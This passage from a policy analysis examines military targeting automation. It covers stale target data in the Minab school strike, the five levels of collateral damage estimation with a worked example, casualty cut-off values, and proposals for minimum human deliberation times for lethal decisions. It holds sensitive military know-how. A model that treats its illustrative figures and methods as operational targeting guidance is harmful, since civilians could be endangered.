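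Both explanations can be true. Maven didn't create the error, but its speed allowed commanders to cut the hours in which an analyst might have found it. Commanders who shorten a review because they expect software to catch old data need to know whether it can. A simple test would be to plant 50 outdated entries in a copy of the database and count how many the software flags.

### Whether a pause before launch would have helped

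Rereading the same file during a pause would probably have changed nothing. According to The Decoder, staff used seven-year-old imagery. If so, it was recent enough to show the wall and probably the playground. Semafor reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new images with old ones. The approving officer therefore needed to ask what had changed since the target was first listed.

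Ten minutes might have been enough to compare two images and look the building up on a public map. Doing this for a thousand targets would take about 167 hours, or one long day for 20 analysts. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so American staff could have done the work before it began.

Commanders had reason to hurry once the campaign had begun. The first wave of an air campaign benefits from surprise, and enemy ships and officers may scatter if it comes late. But commanders could have left a doubtful building out of the first wave without delaying the other strikes. If they had waited until that night to strike it, the school would probably have been empty, even if nobody had discovered the mistake.

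### Expiry dates, fresh images and triggers for review

An approver can refuse any target whose last proper review is too old. Suppose that 1% of listed buildings change use each year. The chance that an entry is out of date after t years is then

1 − exp(−0.01t)

Among 1,000 entries that analysts last reviewed seven years ago, about 68 would be wrong. If approvals expired after a year, no more than about ten would be wrong at any time, provided that the reviews caught every change. Reviewing all 1,000 entries each year, at two hours per entry, would take one analyst about a working year. A force can estimate the real rate of change by rechecking a random sample of its entries, and can set shorter expiry periods where buildings change use more often.

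An expiry date on a target protects people only if it stops the strike. The warnings in the Minab case were reminders that commanders could bypass. A stricter system would remove expired targets from the strike list until someone reviewed them. If commanders need an emergency override, the system could require them to sign for each target separately, which would make it harder to approve a whole list without scrutiny. Reviewers should also record what new evidence they examined and its date, since staff had reviewed the Minab building repeatedly without correcting the entry.

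The approver can also require a recent image before release and have an analyst compare it with the image used to list the target. For a mobile launcher, the drone overhead may already provide one. But satellite images don't always show what people are doing indoors. A barracks may become a clinic without any visible change, so the analyst should also check public maps, local websites and reports from people who know the area.

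Some events should prompt a new review before the expiry date. If an analyst questions a target in any system, staff could suspend the entry until somebody resolves the doubt, provided the systems share such notes. A new wall or entrance should also prompt a review, as should a change in war aims that suddenly makes a neglected group of targets important.

A mistaken strike should also lead to a review of other targets that relied on data of the same age or from the same source. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command restricted access after Minab to what investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders still launching strikes could have used it. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows such a strike. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop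 Rule* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. Such a pause could cover only the suspect entries on the target list, so commanders could still attack targets that staff had checked recently. If analysts were scarce, they could start with the oldest entries next to homes or schools and leave isolated radar sites for later.

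## Collateral damage estimates and approval by higher authority

Once staff have confirmed that a building is a military target, they still have to estimate how many civilians an attack on it would kill or injure. The US military calls this forecast the collateral damage estimate and uses it to help decide who may approve the attack. A local commander may be able to approve a strike that staff expect to harm no civilians, but a strike with a high estimate may have to go to the defense secretary, so the delay grows with the expected harm.

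The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) gives the fullest public description of the method. The current edition dates from 31 July 2024, according to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026). The school still teaches the same five levels of analysis, so the 2015 text remains a good guide to how estimates work, but it is out of date on casualty limits, which the Pentagon dropped in 2018.

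### The five levels

At each level, an analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilians and civilian buildings inside it. If there are none, the result is "low" and the analyst can stop. Otherwise, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where the hazard area is usually smaller because the attackers accept tighter limits on how they strike.

| Level | What the analyst adds | What a low result allows |
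|---|---|---|
| 1 | A check that someone has identified the target and that the rules of engagement permit the attack, then a search for civilian objects and for dangers such as toxic smoke or flooding | Almost any conventional weapon |
| 2 | The assumption that the weapon is guided | Guided weapons |
| 3 | A particular warhead, fuse and means of delivery | That combination |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, and usually a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is inside the target or underground | That warhead and fuse |
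| 5 | A forecast of civilian casualties by day, by night and during events such as festivals | An attack when the forecast is within the limit |

An attack with a low result can still cause harm. At the first three levels, a low result means that an unprotected person standing outside the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors and limits the expected blast damage to their buildings to under 1%.

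At level 5, the analyst works out the casualties for each affected building as follows:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on whether people are outdoors and how close they are to the explosion. Some targets, including buildings that both soldiers and civilians use, need a level 5 forecast however far away the neighbours are.

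### One building at successive levels

Suppose an enemy headquarters stands 22 metres from a block of flats. The real hazard distances are in restricted tables, so the distances, times and local approver below are illustrative. The rules of engagement set a limit of one expected civilian casualty.

| Level | Hazard radius | Result | Mitigation | Time so far | Who could approve the strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
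| 1 | 500 m | High | None | 5 min | Nobody yet |
| 2 | 250 m | High | Guided bomb | 6 min | Nobody yet |
| 3 | 60 m | High | Chosen warhead with a delayed fuse | 10 min | Nobody yet |
| 4 | 30 m | High | Bomb explodes inside the headquarters | 20 min | Nobody yet |
| 5, by day | 30 m | One casualty, low | Attack only in daylight | 35 min, plus any wait for daylight | Strike cell's commander |
| 5, by night | 30 m | Four casualties, high | None beyond level 4 | 95 min, including an hour to get a decision | Defense secretary or president |

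The flats have 8,000 square feet of floor space, and half of it lies inside the 30-metre radius. At night there are four people per 1,000 square feet, so 16 people are in the affected half. The flats are in the outer part of the hazard area, where the casualty factor is 0.25, so the estimate is four casualties. By day there is one person per 1,000 square feet, and the same calculation gives one casualty.

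Whether these delays are acceptable depends on the target. If it is radio equipment bolted to the building, waiting until morning does little harm to the mission and reduces expected casualties by three. If it is an enemy commander whose visits last an hour on average, the earlier formula for losing a target gives a 44% chance that he leaves within 35 minutes and a 79% chance within 95. He would almost certainly be gone by morning.

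The analyst should also discuss other weapons with the specialists who choose them. A smaller bomb with a level 4 radius of 20 metres would leave the flats outside the hazard area. The collateral damage estimate would then be low, and the strike cell's commander could approve the attack at night. If the smaller bomb would still be effective against the target, spending five more minutes on choosing the weapon could save an hour of waiting for approval and also protect the people in the flats.

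When time is short, aircrew or an air controller on the ground can make a spoken "field" estimate instead. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded method that can increase risk, and it usually leaves out level 4. They also tell staff not to use the estimate as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. The method doesn't limit self-defence, which gives crews a reason to class strikes as self-defence.

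### Casualty cut-off values

The limit in the example is a non-combatant casualty cut-off value. A casualty estimate above it doesn't by itself forbid the strike, but the command must then send the decision to the defense secretary or the president, unless they have delegated that authority.

Cut-offs began partly to speed up decisions. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force officer who ran the drone operations cell in October 2001, told Defense Daily that they grew out of the failure to kill Mullah Omar. Unlike the RAND history, he described the identification as certain. He said a lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Central Command then held a conference to agree on limits in advance. With a limit of six, a general who saw four bystanders could go ahead without further debate.

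The limit was 30 expected casualties for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. During the later campaign against Islamic State, it depended on the target. Gersten said that it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander. The limit was meant to avoid arguments, but at zero it caused delay, because a single expected casualty was enough to send the decision to a higher authority.

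The Pentagon removed cut-offs from its doctrine in 2018, saying it had not found them "either effective or useful". Commanders can still use the rules of engagement to reserve approval of certain attacks for senior officers. But Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argues that without a number or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how much civilian harm they will accept.

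### The campaign against Islamic State

Gersten later became deputy commander for operations and intelligence in the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. He told Defense Daily that he used to ask his superior for permission to exceed the cut-off, until the superior told him to call Central Command directly. He sometimes woke its commander, General Lloyd Austin, to ask for a limit of 15. Austin told him to use his own judgement "100 times out of 100". Discussions could take hours when there was time for them.

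An approver who never refuses adds delay but may still act as a check. Gersten presumably didn't wake a four-star general for a strike he thought weak, so the need to call may have deterred some requests. To find out, a force would have to record the strikes that officers considered and dropped, as well as those they sent up for approval.

David Deptula, the retired general who had complained about slow approvals in 2001, argues that a cut-off of zero goes far beyond what the law requires. He says it prolonged the war and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that lower cut-offs lead to better outcomes for civilians, because commanders far from the people they bomb need something to make them think about the consequences. Both could be right, since a low cut-off could prevent deaths in each strike and still cause others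 by lengthening the campaign. Neither gives figures showing which effect was larger.

The United States relaxed the rules at the end of 2016. Khan (2021), in an investigation for The New York Times, reports that ground commanders gained more authority to call in strikes as the war intensified. Most strikes were dynamic, and staff often replaced the full computer estimate with a quick judgement from a video feed.

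The coalition released about 39,600 weapons in 2017, up from about 30,700 in 2016, according to US Air Force figures. Airwars estimated that coalition strikes probably killed at least 3,900 civilians in 2017, roughly three times its estimate for 2016, so deaths rose much faster than the number of weapons. But the battles for west Mosul and Raqqa, where civilians were trapped in dense neighbourhoods, were also fought in 2017. Some of the increase would probably have happened under the old rules, and these totals can't show how much.

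Khan also found that strikes planned well in advance frequently killed civilians. Slower approval alone would not have prevented those deaths.

### Israel's rules after October 2023

Israel raised the number of civilians its officers could put at risk and let lower-ranking officers approve that risk. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. In earlier conflicts in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They sometimes accepted a risk to five civilians, and rarely to ten or more. In the war that followed the Hamas attack, senior commanders approved a few strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians each.

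The Israeli military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed, but said its forces had consistently used lawful methods. It called the war unprecedented and pointed to the scale of the Hamas attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. According to the newspaper, Israel tightened some limits from November 2023, though they remained looser than before the war.

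These changes removed delay because fewer strikes exceeded the limit and lower-ranking officers could approve the rest. Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions into Gaza in the first seven weeks of the war. The order made that pace easier to sustain, but Israel was also attacking many more kinds of target, so the approval rules alone don't explain the pace. Reports that officers reviewed targets in about 20 seconds concern how carefully people checked a target rather than who could approve the strike.

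A limit on each strike also doesn't limit the total. A hundred strikes that each endanger 20 people put 2,000 at risk, without any strike going to a senior officer for approval. Israel had a limit on the number of civilians its strikes could endanger each day, but removed it early in the war. A daily or weekly limit would bring in senior officers when many individually acceptable strikes together endanger too many people.

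### What the estimate leaves out

Requiring higher approval for strikes with high estimates makes sense if the estimate is a good measure of danger to civilians. Local officers can then decide quickly on the other strikes, while senior officers spend their time on those most likely to kill civilians. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff state in a footnote that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If staff mistake a house for a headquarters, they may count the family inside as fighters and estimate no civilian deaths.

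In July 2016, while the cut-off was still zero for most targets, American forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar, in northern Syria. They reported killing 85 fighters. Khan found that they had hit houses where families were sheltering and had killed more than 120 villagers.

A small chance of misidentification can matter more than the collateral damage estimate. Suppose staff expect one civilian casualty from striking a target identified as a headquarters, but there is a 5% chance that it is a house where a bomb would kill or injure 40 people. The expected toll is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40, or about three. An officer who sees only the estimate will think the strike is within a limit of one casualty. A force could require another check whenever the identification is doubtful, however low the estimate.

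The estimate also leaves out people whose movements staff can't predict, such as drivers and passers-by. Khan obtained 1,311 of the military's assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, and in more than half of those, one or two civilians had entered the target area while the weapon was on its way and been killed. Khan thinks wider camera views or extra drones might have prevented many of these deaths. Waiting an hour for approval would not have revealed someone who arrived in the last few seconds.

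Collateral damage estimates also omit explosions that the bomb sets off. On 17 March 2017, an American bomb aimed at two snipers in west Mosul also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted, according to the Pentagon, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The brigadier general who approved the strike didn't know that the civilians were there, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known. The bomb had a delayed fuse, one of the estimation method's precautions, but this couldn't make up for not knowing who was in the building.

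Old imagery causes similar errors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) required imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. By 2015, an analyst whose newest imagery was more than 90 days old had to warn the commander of the added risk. The imagery that staff reportedly used for the Minab school was far older than either limit allowed.

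Measuring the usual size of these errors requires comparing estimates with results. Defense Daily's *U.S. Collateral Damage Estimation Process Could Benefit from Real-World Data* reports that studies in 2010 and 2018 called for this comparison. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, said it had not happened in his more than 20 years of work on the subject. The Pentagon replied that it is generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimating tool because many other things influence civilian casualties. That is a fair objection to crediting a tool with lives saved, but investigators can still compare forecasts with deaths. If staff forecast 20 casualties across 50 strikes and investigators find 60, the forecasts are too low. Correcting the method could also help attackers, since some estimates may be too high and may hold back strikes without good reason, according to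 Defense Daily.

### Automating the estimate

Software already does part of this work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved two programs by 2009, and the Pentagon has since adopted the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, which it says makes estimates faster and more automated. But the Joint Targeting School still requires students to pass without the automated system. Students get 90 minutes for the practical exam with an electronic worksheet and 105 with a calculator. If those time limits are realistic, arithmetic is only a small part of the work.

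A computer can measure distances and draw hazard areas almost instantly, but finding out how many people are in a building is harder. Garlasco said that he relied on old census figures when he worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he later helped a university develop tools that use mobile phone data. The New York Times reported that the Israeli military also used phone data in Gaza, often relying on a model based mainly on phone use across a neighbourhood instead of watching the particular building.

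A neighbourhood average can be badly wrong for one house. Khan found that families gathered under one roof for protection as fighting intensified, which would leave some houses empty and others crowded. Phones also run out of power. A force that relies on such a model should test it, both before and during fighting, against buildings where it knows the number of people inside.

Even a perfect estimate of civilian harm would not settle whether an attack is lawful. The rule of proportionality prohibits civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Three expected civilian deaths might be excessive for an attack on a spare radio mast but not for one on a launcher about to fire at a town. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and the ICRC's commentary on the treaty leaves commanders considerable room for judgement.

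A numerical limit can make that judgement worse. If the cut-off is ten and the estimate is eight, staff may stop looking for ways to reduce it to two, although the law requires them to take feasible precautions first. They may also come to treat eight as acceptable whatever the target's military value. Faster software would increase these risks if commanders used the time it saved only to approve more strikes.

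A commander without a casualty estimate still has to guess how many people will die, and nobody can check the guess afterwards. A written estimate records what staff assumed and lets investigators compare it with the result. Automation is therefore best used to produce the estimate quickly, with a range instead of a single figure and the time when someone last observed the target building. The commander can then use the minutes saved to decide whether the attack is worth the expected harm, or to get a newer picture.

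## Setting a minimum time for a lethal decision

When faster software saves commanders time, nothing requires them to spend it thinking. Several scholars and campaigners want rules that guarantee time for thought, but most don't say how much.

### Standards without a number

The philosopher Peter Asaro asks that people who make lethal decisions have time to deliberate. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on military robots, takes a similar position. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, by the committee's chair, Sharkey, lists "sufficient time for deliberation" among the conditions for meaningful human control. This time is for considering what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack might harm. The guidelines also call for people to know what is happening in the target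 area and be able to call off the attack quickly.

Sharkey bases this on the difference between fast, automatic reasoning and slow, deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning settles on one answer, suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone looks around and sees a wolf hunting the man's goats. Deliberate reasoning can catch such mistakes, but stress or a deadline easily disrupts it.

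He then grades five ways of sharing a decision with software. He prefers that a person study the target and start the attack. He might accept a person choosing from a list of suggested targets, if there is time to assess each one. He rejects having software pick a single target for a person to approve, because people tend to accept the suggestion. He also rejects giving a person only a short time to veto an attack that will otherwise go ahead, which he argues undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. Finally, he rejects leaving people out altogether.

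"Sufficient" is hard to apply without a test. Two officers could disagree about whether 20 seconds was enough for the launcher beside the farmhouse, and Sharkey's guidelines give them no way to settle it. One possible test is whether further checking would still prevent more harm than the delay causes. In the earlier example with a mean stay of ten minutes, it stopped doing so after about 75 seconds. Taken literally, Sharkey's standard would forbid a ship to use automatic fire against a supersonic missile, because seven seconds is too short for the deliberation he describes.

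In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), a US Air Force lawyer, objects to other parts of the committee's standard. He points out that armies have lacked full knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a rock can't be called back once thrown. He proposes judging a weapon by time, geography and discernment together, so that a weapon that does poorly on one must make up for it on the others. Geography covers the size of the area where the weapon may strike and whether civilians live there. Discernment is how well the weapon tells targets apart before striking.

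Cook's "time" is the period from when a person can no longer stop or divert the weapon to the last moment it could strike, and shorter is better. An air-to-air missile scores well because it flies for only a few minutes. A planned submarine-hunting vessel that could operate for 90 days without human contact scores worse, and a landmine that stays active for decades scores very badly. Because this factor doesn't measure time to think, a gun that fires a tenth of a second after an operator's careless approval would score extremely well.

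A careful decision can go out of date before the weapon strikes, a danger that Cook's factor still covers but a minimum deliberation time misses. A force could set both a minimum time for the person to decide and a maximum time for the weapon to act on the decision. Cook suggests enforcing the maximum by making the submarine hunter surface regularly and check in with an operator.

### The five-second floor

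Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement. The rule would apply by default to lethal decisions about people or "platforms", such as aircraft and vehicles, when the engagement isn't time-critical. It would exclude systems that intercept incoming grenades, rockets, shells and other munitions. Commanders could waive it for operational need, and they or their services could set longer times.

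Viteznik illustrates the problem with an imaginary intelligence officer on a destroyer. Software reports with 94% confidence that a fast attack craft is closing on the officer's carrier group, and recommends engaging it. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what might account for the other 6%. She can't check, for example, whether the radio signal that the software linked to the craft came from it. She approves the strike, and the system logs her approval.

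The five-second rule might not help this officer. Viteznik makes it the default only for engagements that aren't time-critical, and a fast craft closing on a carrier group sounds time-critical. She doesn't define the term, but if it covers every target that might escape or attack soon, the rule would apply to little besides buildings and parked equipment.

A legislator would also have to decide when the clock starts and stops. If it stops when the weapon hits, a missile that flies for 18 seconds satisfies the rule even if the operator approved its launch instantly. It would be better to stop the clock at the last moment when a person can still prevent the strike. The clock should start when the evidence appears on the operator's screen, because a recommendation may arrive before the video that supports it.

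The rule also needs to state what happens if five seconds pass and nobody has decided. Viteznik's wording requires time to elapse but doesn't explicitly require anyone's approval. A machine that waited five seconds and then fired unless somebody objected could therefore comply, even though Sharkey rejects this kind of short veto. For a strike on a launcher or a building, the law could require the weapon to hold fire until someone approves.

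Batches of targets create another loophole. If software recommends 100 targets at once and the waiting periods all run at the same time, one reviewer can approve the whole list after five seconds. If each target needs its own five seconds, the list takes a little over eight minutes, but one person could still approve 5,760 targets in an eight-hour day.

### The evidence for five seconds

Viteznik takes her lower limit from studies of drivers who retake control of automated cars. She reports that drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimally effective picture of their surroundings. Their understanding improves noticeably up to about seven seconds and more slowly after that. Five seconds is halfway between the two. She describes driving as a close civilian comparison in a field with little direct research. She doesn't name the studies, so readers can't tell how many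 drivers took part or how the researchers measured understanding.

The comparison is reasonable as a lower limit. Drivers and weapons operators both supervise a machine and may suddenly have to take over. If drivers need at least three seconds to make sense of a familiar road, operators who have just looked up from another task probably need at least that long to make sense of a crowded radar display.

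But driving is a much weaker guide to how long an operator needs. Drivers need to know where the other cars are and whether to brake or steer, and they can usually see this through the windscreen. Operators may have to work out who is in a vehicle, whether they may lawfully attack it and who else would be hurt, and they may need to ask for another video feed or call an analyst to find out. Drivers can also slow down while they work out what is happening, but nobody can undo a strike.

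The comparison can also make five seconds look too long. An analyst who has watched a launcher for half an hour already knows the scene and may need only a moment to confirm that nothing has changed. An analyst who first sees the launcher when the recommendation appears is more like the driver. A force might therefore do better to set a longer minimum for people who are new to a target than for people who have been following it.

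Viteznik bases her upper limit on research into tools that help soldiers tell friend from foe. Identification became significantly worse when position reports arrived about ten seconds late. She infers that waiting longer than this can have real drawbacks, and that a five-second delay leaves a margin.

These results concern old information rather than long deliberation. A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second moves 150 metres in ten seconds, so a soldier whose display shows where it was ten seconds ago may mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one. Giving the soldier ten more seconds with an up-to-date display wouldn't cause this error. The results therefore support keeping the display current during any pause, but they don't show that the pause should stay under ten seconds.

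Viteznik also points to delays that American systems already tolerate, including slow data links and the few seconds in which Aegis and Patriot crews can intervene. The delays from slow links are accidental and can leave the operator with worse information. She puts the crews' windows in the "low single-digit seconds", which may be less than five. These windows show that engineers can preserve some time for people in a fast system, but not that the system could allow five seconds.

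Viteznik's combat example is the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. Viteznik accepts that this doesn't prove a five-second floor would have saved the aircraft. The interceptor's flight took up part of that time, so the operator may have had less than five seconds to decide. If so, the floor would have given some extra time. But Patriot had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and Viteznik would exclude missile interceptions, so her rule would not have guaranteed the crew any time to discover that mistake.

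### What five seconds would cost and gain

The earlier calculations show that a minimum time would have little downside in the cases it covers. In the aircraft example below, a crew first has reason to fire when the aircraft is 50 km away, flying at 250 metres per second, and must stop it at least 20 km from the ship. The interceptor and processing times are the same as before.

| Target | Time to decide | Does the floor apply? | Effect of a five-second wait |
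|---|---|---|---|
| Grenade fired at a vehicle | None | No | The grenade hits |
| Supersonic missile | 7 s | No | 2 s left |
| Subsonic missile | 51 s | No | 46 s left |
| Threatening aircraft | 88 s | Only if it isn't time-critical | 83 s left |
| Launcher with a mean stay of 10 minutes | Unknown | Only if it isn't time-critical | 0.8% of launchers escape |
| Building on a target list | Hours or more | Yes | Almost none |

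The floor would certainly apply only to the building, where waiting does almost no harm. It would not apply to the subsonic missile, even though the crew has time to wait five seconds and might discover that the "missile" is an aircraft. Viteznik's exclusions depend on the type of target, so they cover slow munitions as well as fast ones. Congress could instead exclude engagements with a decision window shorter than, say, 15 seconds, which would still exempt the supersonic missile but not the subsonic one.

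A minimum time that applies mostly where delay does little harm can still be worthwhile if people are rushing those decisions for no reason. Suppose an analyst would otherwise decide about a possible launcher after two seconds. Under the earlier assumptions about accuracy, waiting until five seconds reduces the error rate from about 38% to 31%. If each error leads to four deaths and launchers stay for ten minutes on average, the longer wait avoids about 0.27 expected deaths from errors and adds about 0.01 from launchers that escape.

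Five seconds would still be much too short in this example. Waiting about 75 seconds, the best time, would avoid another 1.1 expected deaths and add about 0.2. Viteznik describes her number as a minimum, but a busy analyst may treat the end of the countdown as permission to approve. The display could discourage this by replacing the countdown with a list of unfinished checks.

### The draft rules in Geneva

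States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts, known as the GGE on LAWS, negotiated elements of a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), its draft as of that December, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use of these weapons lawful.

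The draft listed ways to achieve this, including having a human assess the legal obligations and limiting the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. Another was to ensure that someone could deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner". The limit on duration, like Cook's test, restricts how long the machine may operate by itself. The draft set no minimum time for a person to decide.

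The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) strongly supported keeping these measures. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states not to lose the detail in the paragraph on human judgement and control. But the ICRC's representative told the group that the measures "don't prescribe specific thresholds", such as a maximum area or a maximum operating time, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the final session. The representative was partly arguing that the measures should be compulsory, since states could still fit the details to each case.

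The representative added that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which they could do partly by setting limits beforehand, but doesn't necessarily require direct human control of the weapon. Canada likewise said people could exercise control before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that if indirect control is enough, human involvement could become "merely remote or procedural".

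Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout an autonomous weapon's operation. Its delegate said that in air defence, for example, a person would probably be unable to intervene meaningfully against threats that arrive within seconds. The delegate also thought that constant human control contradicted the idea of an autonomous weapon.

This objection is sound for a supersonic missile, but a crew has time to intervene when the threat is a subsonic missile or a slow drone. States could require that crews be able to intervene when there is enough time, and that people set tighter limits in advance when there isn't.

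Delegates also argued about word order. The chair proposed replacing "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgement". Israel welcomed the change because some readers might take the old phrase to require continuing human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" attached to both nouns. The order matters because a limit built into the software, such as a boundary the weapon can't cross, could count as control without anyone supervising the weapon at the time.

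The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report required control and human judgement, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. His summary mentioned no minimum time. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. On the day of adoption, Turkey had said that it understood the references to control and human judgement as setting no new legal standard and not requiring constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript.

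Even if states agreed on a minimum time, it might not cover software that only recommends targets. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) discusses a report that describes these systems as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. A Patriot battery would seem to qualify even when its crew approves every shot, because it can also fire automatically. It is less clear whether a program that sends a list of buildings to a strike cell would qualify. Read literally, the description might include the program if it belongs to a network that could complete an attack alone. Otherwise, the minimum time would not apply to an analyst who approves the program's suggestions in two seconds.

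The report isn't binding, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes how states failed to agree in November to negotiate a treaty. A common minimum time would be especially hard to agree on because decisions under the Convention need consensus, and Russia told the preparatory meeting that each state should choose its own forms and methods of human control.

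### American policy

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2012 edition, which Cook quotes, also required displays that trained operators could readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These features help people use the time they have, but don't guarantee them any time to decide.

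The Pentagon issued a new edition of the directive in January 2023. Sari (2026) notes that it defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment reserved to the operator. Viteznik objects that the directive doesn't explain what counts as judgement. In her view, an operator can comply by approving a recommendation after merely scanning it, and a force may even comply without a human approving the particular engagement.

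The directive's vagueness has some advantages, because it has to cover both a gun that stops rockets and a drone that searches the sea for submarines, and one minimum time would suit neither. But the Pentagon could leave the directive general and still require each programme to state how many seconds its operators will have and what they can check in that time. Testers could then see whether operators completed those checks in the time stated.

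Congress has also considered limits on military AI. A summary of the *AI Guardrails Act* from Senator Slotkin's office lists three uses that the bill would prohibit: launching nuclear weapons, domestic mass surveillance, and lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The summary describes the third prohibition as ensuring that humans set the "left and right parameters" for lethal force, but it mentions no minimum time. A commander who set those limits a month before an attack might therefore satisfy the bill, even if nobody considered the particular target.

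### Fixed floors, scaled floors and a duty to explain

A fixed minimum time is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because software can lock the firing control until the time is up and nobody has to judge whether the operator thought hard enough. But it requires the same five-second wait for a radar on an empty hill as for a house in a city.

A scaled minimum would give more time where a mistake would do more harm. Viteznik suggests longer times where an action is hard to reverse, many civilians live nearby, or the type of target is unclear. A force might require five seconds for the radar, 30 seconds for the launcher beside the farmhouse, and two minutes for a vehicle parked among flats. If mobile targets stay in place for ten minutes on average, the force would lose about 5% of them during a 30-second wait and about 18% during a two-minute wait. Jamming and decoys would need no wait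 because they are reversible.

Staff can base the minimum time on the number of civilians nearby only if they know that number. At Minab, they had recorded a school as part of a naval base, so this method could have given it one of the shortest times. A safer rule would treat an area as crowded unless someone had recently observed that it wasn't. The minimum time could also depend on the type of target. The Red Cross wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, because other objects can return to civilian use. A bus that recently carried soldiers may now be carrying families, so a strike on it should need a longer check than a strike on a tank.

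A third option is to set no minimum but make people explain unusually quick decisions. The system would record how much time was available and how much the operator used, and anyone who used less than, say, a quarter of it would have to give a reason. A crew with 51 seconds to fire at a subsonic missile would have to explain firing after four, but a crew with seven seconds to fire at a supersonic missile would not have to explain firing after five. A strike on a launcher has no known deadline, so the force could instead measure against the decision time that its own tests show to be worthwhile. If that were 75 seconds, an analyst who approved a strike after ten would need a reason, such as seeing the launcher's crew raise a missile to fire.

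This fits the law better than a fixed number does, because the law also depends on what was feasible in the circumstances. Investigators could also ask about earlier decisions. If a ship had only seven seconds because its commander had kept a radar aircraft on the ground, the commander should explain that choice too. But an explanation comes after the strike, too late to save anyone killed by it. Officers may also learn to use the same phrase each time, and those who fear blame may wait too long. Reviewers would have to read a sample of the explanations and count the targets lost by waiting.

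A force could combine these options. For planned strikes, and others where nobody is in immediate danger, it could lock the firing control for a short fixed time, and for longer when civilians are nearby. For air defence, it could rely mainly on the duty to explain, since a lock that is usually harmless may be fatal when a radar detects a missile late.

Waivers would need similar limits. A commander who could suspend a five-second minimum for an entire campaign might do so on the first night, when staff are approving the most targets. But spending five seconds on each of 1,000 planned targets would take one reviewer about 83 minutes, or 20 reviewers about four minutes. A commander who asked for a waiver should have to explain what the force would lose in those four minutes.

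## Designing a pause that improves judgement

Software can keep a firing control locked for five seconds, but the operator may spend that time watching the countdown. Researchers have tested, mostly with civilian tasks, whether delays make people question a machine's advice. Many researchers delayed the advice so that people could form their own view first. A minimum deliberation time instead starts once the recommendation is on the screen.

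### Delaying the advice or answering first

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) found that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded more slowly. *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (Park, 2020) reports in more detail that people making simple visual judgements with an algorithm's help followed good advice more, and bad advice somewhat less, when the algorithm was slow. Interviews showed that they had often used the wait to think about the task and compare their own reasoning with the algorithm's.

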